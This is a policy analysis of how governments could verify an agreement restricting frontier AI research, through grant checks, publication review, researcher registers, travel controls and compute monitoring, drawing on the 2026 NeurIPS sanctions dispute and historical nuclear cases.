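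Cole Donovan, a former White House science official now at the campaign group Stand Up for Science, warned that the list of restricted countries might even include allies (Zhang 2026, *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*). At the end of the Biden administration, 17 European Union countries faced US restrictions on semiconductor exports, which could count as relating to national security.

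The proposal attracted 496,769 public comments by 13 July. *Proposed Grantmaking Reforms Prompt Huge, Negative Response* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that one analysis of the published comments found about 95% opposed and 1% in favour. Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) cites another that found 94% opposed and 6% in favour. The comments are a poor measure of opinion on joint research with China, because only about a tenth of them were public at the time and they concerned the whole regulation, which would also give political appointees the final say over grants and make grants easier to cancel.

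OMB planned to finish the rule by 1 October, but Congress delayed it with a temporary spending law, which President Trump signed on 2 September. Section 157 of the law bars OMB from finalising the rule, or a substantially similar one, until after 11 December 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

In early December the ban was still a proposal, and Congress had not extended the block. 5 Calls' *Oppose OMB's Political Attacks on Scientific Research* (2026), a campaign page updated on 4 December, urged Congress to make the block permanent. Parts of the regulation may still take effect through individual agencies. According to AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from a biologists' association, NSF removed the provisions of its own draft policy that rested only on OMB's proposal, but other agencies were adopting parts of the proposal.

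### What these checks miss

Much scientific cooperation is informal. Two researchers can discuss a failed experiment by email, comment on each other's drafts or help fix each other's code without sharing a grant or a paper. If a ban makes co-authorship dangerous, some will keep collaborating this way. Comparing forms with publications will not detect this work, because neither records it.

Privately funded research is a larger gap for AI. Companies build most frontier models, and a company that takes no federal grants files no grant forms. Even at a university, the proposed ban would cover only federally funded work, so a professor could work with Americans on a federal grant and with a Chinese laboratory on a foundation grant. A bill from Representative John Moolenaar would narrow this gap. As Zhang describes it, researchers who hold a federal grant could not work with any entity on the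 government's restricted lists, whoever funds the work. The bill would not cover researchers without federal grants.

Researchers can get around either kind of rule through a third country. A French laboratory, for example, can carry ideas between separate American and Chinese projects. The word "multilateral" in the proposed rule would cover a single project with all three countries, but probably not two separate ones. To detect this, a monitor would have to follow the French researchers' other work and then show that they had carried a particular idea from one project to the other.

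### Whether joint research is worth restricting

Supporters of restrictions worry most about know-how that never appears in a paper. A close collaborator learns which approaches failed, how to run delicate equipment and whom to ask for help. If the collaborator's institution also serves the Chinese military, American taxpayers may be paying to train a rival's weapons researchers. Opponents reply that most of the value of open research is in the published results, which Chinese researchers can read anyway. This is persuasive for ordinary academic machine learning, where code and papers circulate freely, but much less so for a project with a defence laboratory on a technique that is hard to learn from a paper.

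Critics argue that the United States would lose valuable research too. Joint AI papers have more impact than comparable papers from one country, and AlShebli and colleagues found that China was the most valuable partner for American-led teams. Supporters can answer that scientists would find other partners, and that a government may reasonably give up some good papers to slow a rival. Nobody knows how much research the United States would lose or how much China would slow, so this argument is largely inconclusive.

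Stand Up for Science told OMB that one Chinese researcher in an international consortium could force federally funded Americans to leave it, since the other members would be unlikely to expel their Chinese colleagues. Physics collaborations can have more than a thousand members, and Zhang notes that the rule could cut off grants for American work at the Large Hadron Collider. OMB says agency heads could approve exceptions. NASA's experience suggests that exceptions would be rare. According to one analysis, the bureaucracy of seeking permission heavily discourages NASA's leaders from even proposing projects with China. Donovan expects universities to be just as cautious.

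There is also a security argument against a ban. American scientists who work with Chinese laboratories learn what those laboratories can do, and a government that forbids the contact loses some of that knowledge. But Chinese scientists also learn about American laboratories this way, and neither side is likely to show visitors its secret projects.

On balance, the evidence favours restricting only named institutions and sensitive technologies, with disclosure for everything else. This would also be easier to monitor, because an official can check authors' affiliations against a list of military-linked universities, whereas under a general ban officials would have to judge thousands of harmless projects.

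### Whether a rival could use the same records

If the two governments agreed to stop joint research, Chinese officials checking US compliance could read the same papers as American officials and search public databases of US grants. They could not read confidential disclosure forms or make an American university explain a suspicious acknowledgement in a paper. American officials would face the same obstacles in China, where the largest academic database cut many foreign users off from some of its collections in 2023.

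Any violation of a ban on joint research involves people in both countries, so each government can investigate the participants on its own territory. If a professor in Ohio is secretly working with one in Shanghai, Chinese officials can question the professor in Shanghai without needing access to Ohio.

The governments could also exchange lists of the projects they had found. If the American list had 40 projects, the Chinese list had 35, and 30 were on both, they would have found 45 in total. Fifteen of these would need an explanation because only one side knew of them. The governments could also use the overlap to estimate roughly how many projects both had missed. If each found projects independently of the other, the expected total would be 40 × 35 / 30, or about 47, so about two would remain hidden. The actual number hidden would probably be higher, because researchers who conceal a project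 from one government are likely to conceal it from the other.

The exchange would fail if either government wanted the collaboration to continue. China could omit from its list scientists it had secretly recruited in the United States, and American investigators would have to find them without its help. Even complete and honest lists would not cover restricted research that either country was doing alone.

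## Monitoring limits on publication

A ban on publishing is much easier to police than a ban on working together. A paper normally lists its authors, their institutions and a date, and describes their work. A rival government can read it without anyone's permission, and a single forbidden paper is enough to prove a violation.

AI researchers also publish through code repositories, blog posts, talks and the release of trained models, so the rule has to define which of these count as publication. An anonymous post describing a method would prove that someone had broken the rule, but not who or in which country.

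The value of compliance with a publication ban depends on the ban's purpose. If governments want to stop methods from spreading, a drop in published papers serves that aim. Scher expects that if leading laboratories neither published nor leaked their methods, outsiders would have to learn from open research, perhaps several months behind the frontier. If governments want to stop the research itself, they can learn little from a lack of papers, because the work may be continuing in secret.

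### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS briefly barred papers from a large group of Chinese companies, apparently by accident. The foundation that runs the conference is a Californian non-profit, so it must follow US sanctions law wherever the conference meets. On 23 March it released a handbook for authors and reviewers. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026) reproduces the handbook's original clause, in which the foundation wrote that it could not legally provide "services" to people representing sanctioned institutions. It counted peer review, editing and publishing as services.

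The clause linked to a US Treasury search tool that covers several sanctions lists with very different effects. The strictest, the SDN list, names people and entities Americans may not deal with. The tool also covers a list of companies that the Treasury associates with China's military, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. That list only stops Americans from trading the companies' securities, but an author who followed the link would have concluded that Huawei's researchers could not submit papers.

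On 25 March the China Computer Federation, a professional society, called on Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. The next day the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a much larger federation, accused the conference of bringing "political hegemony" into academic life, according to Tang (2026) in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*. Some researchers outside China objected too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no tie to a listed institution, refused to review any papers that year, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

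CAST went further on Friday 27 March, announcing in its *Statement* (2026) that it would stop paying for scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026. Researchers applying for CAST project funding could also no longer list papers from the conference as "representative achievements". Baptista reported for Reuters that NeurIPS soon reversed its policy and limited the ban to the SDN list. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said it had never meant to restrict anyone beyond what the law required. Tang put the number of Chinese entities on the SDN list at about 873, so the narrower rule still excluded many Chinese organisations.

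CAST kept its penalties in place after the apology. A Chinese scientist who helped run the review process in earlier years told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers.

The conference opened in Sydney on 6 December, with smaller sites in Atlanta and Paris. It had 7,896 main-track papers and about 35,000 attendees, according to Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*. The number of papers was about 49% higher than in 2025. The organisers invited Liu Tie-Yan, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, to speak in the main hall. NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 spans three continents for the first time* (2026) describes Liu as the first person to receive such an invitation while employed by a mainland Chinese university or research institute.

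The boycott did not cripple the conference, but it may still have reduced Chinese participation. Sokolov and Kogan's total does not separate papers by country, and growth elsewhere could hide a fall in Chinese submissions. Chinese researchers did not submit fewer papers to IJCAI, another AI conference, after the China Computer Federation lowered the conference's ranking, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 in review* (2026). Visa problems did more than the ranking to keep them from attending. The comparison is rough, though, because a lower ranking is a weaker deterrent than an open call for a boycott.

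The conference's policy has since become less clear. By early December NeurIPS (2026) had cut the eligibility section of its handbook to one line, which refers authors to guidelines from the US State Department. But the Treasury keeps the SDN list, so authors can no longer tell from that section which list applies.

### Who can enforce a publication rule

The foundation could enforce its rule without police powers because it controlled something researchers wanted. It only needed to know who employed each author. NeurIPS requires authors to keep an online profile that lists their current affiliations, and may reject a paper without review if the profile is out of date. But authors fill in these profiles themselves, so a researcher who worked at both a sanctioned company and a university could list only the university. The organisers have no payroll records to check.

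A conference also controls only its own programme. An excluded author loses the prestige of appearing there but can still post the paper online the same day. Only a government with power over the author can prevent that, and for an author in Shanghai that means the Chinese government.

Chinese organisations had a different kind of power, because the conference depended on Chinese labour. NeurIPS (2025) reported 21,575 submissions and 21,921 technical reviewers for that year's conference. A boycott by Chinese researchers would have reduced the number of papers and, if it had included reviewers, made the remaining papers hard to judge. Other publishers depend on China too. The Wire China reports that authors based in China led 40% of the 40,000 articles that the New York-based Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025, double the 2020 figure.

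CAST's penalties were milder than a full boycott. They applied only to its own travel and project funding, and CAST still recognised the influence of NeurIPS papers that China's national scientific societies had evaluated.

Chinese pressure probably hastened the reversal, though it is hard to say by how much. The foundation's explanation is plausible, because the law never required the wider ban and critics outside China were complaining too. The foundation continued to exclude entities on the SDN list, which it did consider a legal duty. The episode is therefore weak evidence that a boycott could defeat a rule the US government had imposed.

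Even the narrower exclusion depends on an untested reading of the law. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* notes that no court has directly ruled on whether peer review is a forbidden service. The Transmitter reports that in 2004 the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have made journals seek permission to edit papers from embargoed countries. In 2019 the US Department of Commerce settled a similar dispute over reviewers from Huawei by clarifying that its export controls did not cover peer review. The Treasury had not issued a similar clarification for NeurIPS by the end of March 2026, so the foundation had to interpret the sanctions itself.

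If the two governments agreed on a publication limit, publishers, funders and employers in both countries could enforce it. A limit that only one country wants gives the other a reason to build its own conferences. In the weeks after the dispute, CAST and other Chinese bodies asked the organisers of domestic AI conferences how to make the events more competitive, according to The Wire China. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the NeurIPS organising committee, wrote, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others." If Chinese researchers move their best work to domestic venues, American monitors will have to track those venues.

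### Review before publication

Unlike the NeurIPS rule, which sorted papers by author, an agreement to restrict frontier research would have to sort them by content, so someone would have to read them before publication.

Scher describes two procedures for declared organisations and high-risk researchers. Under pre-publication review, they would send finished results to the verification authorities, perhaps a technical body staffed by the countries in the agreement, which would check for restricted research. Under pre-registration, they would submit their research plans before starting work. Software could do much of the reading for both, and probably would have to, given how many reviewers NeurIPS needs each year. Researchers would also have to change their habits, because computer scientists often develop code in public repositories, where anyone can see a method long before a paper exists.

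Registration can provide some evidence of intent. If a laboratory registers a plan to improve the reading of X-rays and inspectors later find it testing a new way to train large language models, it can hardly claim to have misunderstood the rules. Scher argues that once plans are registered, a violation must come either from the authorities' misjudgement or from someone deliberately avoiding the process. But a covert project would not register, so Scher expects the procedure mainly to prevent accidental violations.

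Both procedures depend on predicting what research will lead to, which is often impossible. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer in 2017, tested it mainly on translation. A reviewer would have had little reason to stop a paper about translating English into German, yet the design became the basis of today's language models. Small experiments can also mislead reviewers. Scher cites research showing that several of the most important algorithmic improvements bring different benefits at small and large scale, so an idea that looks minor in a registered trial could matter a great deal at large scale.

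The papers that received awards from NeurIPS (2026) in December include both easy and hard cases for a reviewer. One helps ecologists decide which wildlife photographs and recordings to check by hand, and a reviewer could approve it in minutes. *Nemotron-Cascade*, from the chip company Nvidia, trains a reasoning model on one type of task at a time. Its 14-billion-parameter model beat the much larger model it learned from on three coding tests, which makes the method an obvious candidate for restriction. A third paper measures whether two neural networks that solve the same task organise information differently. That might help researchers make models safer or more capable, and a reviewer could not tell which from the paper.

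NeurIPS avoids such predictions by rejecting research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". Reviewers can usually tell an author's goal from the paper, but a similar rule against research aimed at building superintelligence would not have covered the transformer, whose inventors did not have that goal.

Reviewers would also have trouble learning from their mistakes. They may eventually see the consequences of approving a dangerous paper, but if they block a harmless one, nobody finds out what it would have led to. Officials who fear blame for approving dangerous papers will probably block harmless ones often.

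Existing systems for reviewing research plans have an easier task. In the United States, ethics boards review studies on human subjects and the Food and Drug Administration reviews clinical trials. Both mainly consider harm to participants, which is easier to foresee than what other scientists will do with a result. Even so, Scher considers these reviews much slower than an automated system could be.

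### Legal precedents for secrecy

The US Atomic Energy Act treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as classified by default. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it first. The approach suits a subject with fairly clear boundaries. It would suit AI less well, because the same improvement in training can serve a translation service or a frontier model, and classifying every such improvement would make much of ordinary computer science secret.

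Under the Invention Secrecy Act, inventors can disclose their inventions unless a government agency orders secrecy. Agencies learn of inventions through patent applications, which the government can read before they are made public. A company that keeps its training methods as trade secrets doesn't apply for patents on them, so this kind of screening would miss much of frontier AI research.

A law can also leave the decision to publish to someone with little information. During the Second World War, American physicists submitted papers on fission to the journal *Physical Review* but held back their publication. In 1946 its editor, John Tate, had to decide whether to print several of them, including those on the discovery of plutonium. APS News (2024) quotes a document from the time that said much could now be disclosed but did not recommend releasing any specific information. The journal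 printed the plutonium papers, but the surviving letters do not show how Tate decided.

### Reading the open literature

Monitors can learn a good deal from papers that nobody has tried to suppress. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, systematically collects and analyses scientific literature alongside its inspections. Scher thinks this practice would transfer easily to AI. A monitor could list the people who publish on subjects close to restricted research, follow how their topics change, and compare the equipment they describe with what their laboratory has declared. This would work best against people who do not hide their work, such as a researcher who publishes a forbidden method out of conviction.

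Rivals can use the same papers to catch up. In February 1941 the Soviet physicist V. A. Maslov wrote to the country's defence commissar about the military use of atomic energy. He wrote in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) that recent papers, most of them from abroad, indicated that a chain reaction was possible in one type of uranium. A monitor who relies on open publication therefore has to accept that it also spreads knowledge to rivals.

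### Silence as evidence

A year later another Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, looked through foreign journals for new work on fission. He had discovered with Konstantin Petrzhak in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside trigger, and by 1942 he was a lieutenant in the Red Army. According to the Linda Hall Library, nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on fission for two years. Flyorov wrote to Stalin that this meant both the Germans and the Western allies must be working on a bomb, and that the Soviet Union should build one too.

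Flyorov was right about the Americans and the British, but his letter was not enough to settle the question. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he stayed at the front until 1943, when the authorities recalled him because intelligence had confirmed the Western project. The missing papers also could not show how far any country had progressed. Germany had a uranium project too, but it never came close to a bomb.

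The inference was strong because physicists normally race to publish on a discovery as new and exciting as fission, and it would have been very odd for them to stop unless the work had become secret. The war was another possible explanation, since it drew physicists into radar and other work, but it could not easily account for a complete halt in one of the most promising fields in physics.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the reasoning exact:

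odds after silence = odds before × (chance of silence with a secret project / chance of silence without one)

Suppose a monitor initially puts the chance of a secret project at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. This number and those below are invented to illustrate how much the same silence can vary in value as evidence.

| Who has stopped publishing | Chance of silence with a secret project | Chance of silence without one | Suspicion afterwards |
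|---|---|---|---|
| Fission physicists in 1942 | 90% | 5% | 82% |
| An AI company with trade secrets | 90% | 75% | 23% |
| A laboratory under a publication ban that everyone obeys | 100% | 100% | 20% |

AI companies are close to the case in the second row. Those that sell access to their models have a reason to withhold their methods, because competitors would copy them. A monitor who treated every unpublished method as a sign of a state project would suspect most of the industry.

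Research topics also come and go for reasons other than secrecy. Sokolov and Kogan compared the abstracts of papers at the ICLR conference in April 2026 with those at NeurIPS in December. The share that mentioned chain-of-thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, fell by about 40%. A change in fashion is far more likely than the government classification a modern Flyorov might suspect, because the share of papers on coding agents more than doubled over the same period. The two conferences may also attract different work.

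Commercial secrecy also varies between companies. Nvidia sells chips, so it can profit when others learn better ways to use them, which may be one reason its researchers published *Nemotron-Cascade*. A monitor should therefore compare each company with its own past behaviour and business interests. If a company that had long released its methods stopped, that would deserve attention, though the company might only be protecting a method it could sell.

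It is more suspicious when researchers stop publishing if they have few commercial reasons for secrecy. University researchers usually need papers to advance their careers, so it would be strange if several groups in one specialism stopped publishing at once. Even then, a monitor would first have to find out whether a company had hired the researchers.

A general ban on publishing would remove even these clues. Neither law-abiding laboratories nor secret projects would publish, as the table's last row shows, so a monitor could not use publications to tell them apart. An agreement could preserve some of this evidence by forbidding only papers on restricted research and requiring declared organisations to keep publishing their other work. If a team then stopped publishing permitted papers while its staff and budget stayed the same, inspectors would have a reason to ask what it was doing.

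## Monitoring where researchers work and travel

When a researcher stops publishing, a monitor would first want to know where they now work. Tracking all the relevant people is practical only if the group is fairly small. Scher cites estimates that range from thousands, counting only technical staff at frontier AI companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate.

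Other counts are of the same order of magnitude. Digital Science, a research-data company, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). Such counts include many people whose work is far from the frontier, and they can miss company staff who never publish.

The core group may be much smaller. *Article IX*, the companion to the Article VIII text on restricted research, quotes a 2025 estimate by David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget. Inspectors could follow 150 people individually, but a covert project could recruit from the thousands of researchers just below that level.

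Both governments already control where some researchers may work or travel. The United States mainly tries to stop foreigners from taking technology home, while China tries to stop its own experts from taking it abroad.

### American visas and export rules

A proclamation President Trump signed in 2020 bars entry to the United States for many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. Consular officers apply it by examining where an applicant has studied and worked. The proclamation doesn't name the institutions, so applicants may not know whether it covers them. In November 2026 Damien Ma, who leads research at the Carnegie Endowment's China centre, was still calling for its repeal.

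*China in Transition*, published by the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, describes shorter visas and more visa refusals for Chinese researchers in science and engineering. It also notes a new $100,000 fee for applications for H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The fee makes hiring harder but doesn't help the government learn what a researcher will do.

A visa officer checks a person's plans before they arrive. After that, employers do much of the checking under the deemed export rule, which covers sharing controlled technology with foreign colleagues. The rule classifies people by their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. An engineer from Shanghai who has become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, and a Chinese citizen with a US green card is exempt. Employers have to work out which of their technologies are controlled, check their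 employees' status and apply for licences. For many skilled-worker visas, they must also state whether the job requires such a licence.

The rule exempts published information and basic research intended for publication, so it covers little academic machine learning, though it can apply to an unpublished chip design. It doesn't let officials regularly see what employees tell each other, and they depend heavily on companies to keep honest records and report their own mistakes.

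### Chinese limits on leaving the country

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad, according to *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026). China had long applied such limits to nuclear scientists, important university researchers and executives of state companies. On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval too, even for short trips. *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流* (黃, 2026) notes that this is not a blanket travel ban and may not apply to every restricted employee's family.

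One motive was the sale of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, to the US company Meta for $2 billion. The deal made officials more worried about losing technology and talent, and Beijing eventually forced Meta to undo it, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

The accounts of travel approvals come from unnamed sources, but China has also published a formal regulation. It takes effect on 15 September, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Article 4, in Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), allows ministries to stop citizens from leaving if those citizens have broken export control or technology trade rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article sets no maximum length for these bans,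 although its other exit bans last between six months and three years.

The ban requires a violation, though some press reports make it sound broader. Asia Times (2026), for example, says it also covers people who "may endanger" that security. A DeepSeek engineer who has broken no rule falls outside this clause, so the reported travel approvals must have some other basis. One possibility is China's 2012 exit and entry law, which already lets ministries stop people who might endanger national security.

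Border officials enforce the regulation. They may ask travellers about the purpose of a trip and demand documents or electronic data. Anyone who writes an invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy. Officials must normally explain an exit ban in writing, but they can withhold the notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Some researchers might therefore learn of a ban only at the airport, though how often this happens is unknown. In a column, the Japanese company Timewell (2026) said it had found neither implementing rules nor a reported use of the technology clause as of 6 November.

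American officials cannot see China's list of restricted researchers, and Chinese officials cannot see US visa files. But a trip between the two countries normally leaves a record in both. If the governments agreed to compare border records, each could notice a trip that the other had failed to report. Comparing records would not reveal a covert project whose staff stayed in their own country.

### How many researchers have moved

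For every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, one person had made "the opposite journey", according to The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The figure comes from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Ma and Binyi Yang published that September. They studied more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025.

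The ratio counts researchers by their country of origin and where they work, not their moves between countries. Carnegie treats the country of a researcher's first degree as their origin, and puts the equivalent figure for 2022 at 46 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every US-origin researcher in China. Someone who studied in Beijing, took a doctorate at Stanford and then returned to Beijing has moved from the United States to China, but is classed as a Chinese-origin researcher working in China and so is not counted in the "one" in 30 to 1.

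The ratio can therefore hide a large return flow. Suppose 300 Chinese-origin researchers work in the United States and 10 US-origin researchers work in China. If 100 of the 300 return to China, the ratio falls from 30:1 to 20:1. The new ratio still suggests a flow towards the United States, although everyone who moved went to China.

Carnegie's other figures show that China has become better at keeping its researchers.

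| NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Share working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Chinese-origin researchers who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin in the US per US-origin in China | 46 | 30 |

Part of the change could come from the 2022 edition's much smaller random sample. Rising Chinese participation at NeurIPS also raises the share of authors working in China, even if nobody moves. The United States still attracts many Chinese researchers, and their share of its AI workforce in the sample rose by 4 percentage points. Recent visa limits may not show in the data yet, because many of these people chose where to study or work years ago, as IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) points out.

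Following the same people over time gives a better measure of movement. Carnegie Endowment (2025) revisited a sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019, of whom 100 were Chinese researchers working in the United States. By 2025, 87 of them were still at American universities or companies, according to Ben's Bites' *CEIP study*. At most 13 had returned to China in six years, and the number may be lower because some may have gone elsewhere or left research.

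Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) describes thousands of Chinese academics leaving, partly because of uncertain funding and heightened scrutiny. This is compatible with Carnegie's finding, since the exodus covers all academic fields and continues into 2026, while Carnegie's group had established careers in AI, where American companies pay very well.

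These studies can help estimate where the world's AI researchers are, but a monitor could not rely on them to find particular people. A researcher who joins a secret project and stops submitting papers disappears from the next sample.

### Employment registers

*Article IX* would require the treaty's own inspectorate to monitor the "employment status and whereabouts" of people who used to do restricted research or who work in related fields. Governments would have to help. The article does not describe how the monitoring would work, but the obvious approach is a register that employers update when a listed person joins or leaves, with checks against payroll, tax and border records.

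Individual job changes would reveal little. If 15% of 20,000 listed researchers changed jobs each year (an invented rate), a monitor would see 3,000 moves, nearly all of them innocent. A cluster of moves would be more informative. If 20 specialists in training large models left several companies within a few months and joined an obscure institute with no products or papers, inspectors would have a good reason to visit the institute.

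A state running a covert project could avoid creating such a cluster by leaving the specialists on their old employers' payrolls or recruiting new graduates who were not yet on the register. It could also falsify the records, since the inspectorate would depend on governments for most of them. Unannounced visits to a random sample of listed people would make falsification riskier, because the state would have to present a convincing employee and workplace for each false entry inspectors checked. A register would work much better against a company or a group of academics, who cannot rewrite tax records.

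Researchers might cooperate more willingly if the register brought them some benefit. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the International Science and Technology Center paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. The grants gave foreign funders a legitimate reason to know where the scientists were and what they were working on. An AI agreement could similarly fund permitted work for people whose jobs it abolished, though matching their salaries would be expensive.

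### Monitored computers and controlled workplaces

A register shows who employs someone. To learn what the person is doing, Scher suggests installing monitoring software on the work devices of high-risk researchers and organisations. Companies and intelligence agencies already use similar tools to log activity and catch employees who copy confidential files. Scher's proposal would add outside inspectors, who would need enough access to confirm compliance. Most of the analysis could be automated so that inspectors would not have to see every message.

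The software would capture restricted work on a company laptop, but not on a personal laptop or a whiteboard. If states did not think software was enough, they might require high-risk researchers to work in controlled environments, such as the secure rooms where US officials handle classified material. The researchers would leave personal devices outside, and inspectors could examine door records and network activity. Scher notes that companies already use such records to find employees who secretly hold a second job.

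Even in such a room, a researcher could think about a forbidden method and write it down at home. The controls would mostly push violations into spare time and onto other computers, making restricted research slower and more awkward. They would also burden everyone doing permitted work, and they would not cover undeclared organisations. Monitoring human staff will also reveal less as AI systems take over more of the research.

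### Why most alarms would be false

Any system that monitors thousands of people, most of them innocent, will produce many false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 20,000 monitored researchers are violators, and that the system detects 80% of violators and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It will catch 16 violators, miss four, and flag about 400 innocent people, so only about 4% of the people it flags will be guilty.

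Grant screening in the earlier example had the same error rates, but a much larger share of its flags, about 29%, were correct because one grantee in 100 had something to hide. Here the rate is one researcher in 1,000. Nobody knows the true rate under an agreement. Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would reduce total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls this speculative. If 1% of the 20,000 researchers carried on, there would be 200 violators, and about 29% of the flags would be correct. As an agreement deters more people, a larger share of the flags will be false.

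The US National Research Council made a similar calculation in 2003 for the polygraph (lie detector) tests that US security agencies use to screen staff. It imagined testing 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, with a polygraph more accurate than it thought likely in practice. The results depended on how suspicious an answer had to be before an employee failed.

| Who goes through the screening | Guilty people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
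|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 researchers, 20 violators (illustrative) | 16 | 400 | 4% |
| The same, with a second independent check of everyone flagged (illustrative) | 13 | 8 | 62% |
| A shortlist of 2,000 researchers that includes 15 of the 20 violators (illustrative) | 12 | 40 | 23% |
| 10,000 employees, 10 spies, sensitive polygraph (National Research Council) | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 employees, 10 spies, cautious polygraph (National Research Council) | 2 | 39 | 5% |

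The sensitive polygraph detects 80% of guilty people, as the hypothetical monitoring system does, but wrongly flags about 16% of the innocent, eight times as many. The cautious setting avoids most of those errors but misses eight of the ten spies. The Council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for agencies to rely on in screening employees. Software that analyzes code and logs may be more accurate, but nobody has measured its error rates on restricted AI research, and the assumed 2% false-positive rate could be too low.

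A second check improves the results a great deal, but only if its errors differ from those of the first. If the software flags a researcher for working late on an unfamiliar project, a reviewer who finds the same late nights suspicious adds nothing. Reading the project's code would be a better second check. A shortlist also helps, but reviewers never examine the five violators who are not on it.

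In the illustrative case, a flagged person is about 40 times as likely to be guilty as someone picked at random, so a flag is well worth a closer look. But dismissing or deporting someone because of a flag would be indefensible, since 24 of every 25 people flagged would be innocent.

### Profiling and repression

False alarms may fall disproportionately on researchers of Chinese origin. A monitoring system could treat trips to China, relatives there or messages in Chinese as warning signs, and many innocent researchers of Chinese origin would have all three. Suppose 8,000 of the 20,000 researchers in the illustrative example were of Chinese origin, and the system wrongly flagged 4% of them but only about 0.7% of the others. The overall rate of false alarms would still be 2%, but 320 of the 400 innocent people flagged would be of Chinese origin. Monitors would notice this only if they measured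 errors separately for each group.

Monitoring would affect many of the field's leading researchers in the United States. 凤凰网 reports that, according to a leaked list, half of the original team at Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China, and that *The Economist* found that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university. The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that many Chinese researchers already hesitate to leave the United States because they fear that officials will not let them back in. It also describes Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher who left Anthropic for Google partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a security threat.

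China does recruit scientists abroad, and the China Initiative's successful cases showed that some have hidden their Chinese funding. This is a reason to check for undeclared ties, whatever a person's ancestry. But the concern there is leaks, which are a different problem from restricted research. If the US government ran a covert project in breach of an agreement, it would probably staff it with American citizens who held security clearances. A monitoring system that concentrated on Chinese immigrants would therefore watch some of the people least likely to be involved.

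Profiling could also make researchers harder to monitor. Those who leave the United States because of constant suspicion take their skills to another country, quite possibly China, where American monitors can learn much less about them.

A repressive government could also use a register of researchers' jobs and movements to stop critics from travelling or punish scientists who planned to emigrate, and present either measure as compliance with an international agreement. China's reported approvals for family travel suggest how such controls can spread beyond researchers. Scher lists political repression, the suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance among the ways governments could misuse verification.

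The proposed safeguards mostly limit what inspectors see. Scher would have software do the routine checking and pass a case to a person only when necessary. *Article IX* would keep as much sensitive information as possible out of reports to the agreement's governing council. These measures would protect trade secrets and private messages from foreign inspectors but would do little to protect a researcher whose own government was misusing the system.

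That researcher would need the right to see the evidence, the right to appeal to someone outside the government, and a date when monitoring would end. *Article IX* provides for none of these. An independent appeal would be especially hard to secure in China, where the new regulation lets officials withhold the reasons for an exit ban.

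## Detecting research through chips, code and models

Almost every new idea in machine learning needs an experiment on AI chips, so researchers' computers might show what they are working on, which employment and travel records do not. How much a monitor would see depends on how many chips those experiments take.

### Why experiments are harder to see than training runs

Training a frontier model in 2025 took roughly 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, based on figures in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Eight H100s and their server draw about 10 kilowatts, so 100,000 H100s would draw about 125 megawatts, enough to power around 100,000 American homes. A site of that size needs big buildings, cooling equipment and a major power connection, all of which satellites can photograph.

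An experiment may need only a few chips for a few hours. Its purpose is also hard to identify, because the same small run could be a student's exercise, a test of a translation system or a step towards superintelligence.

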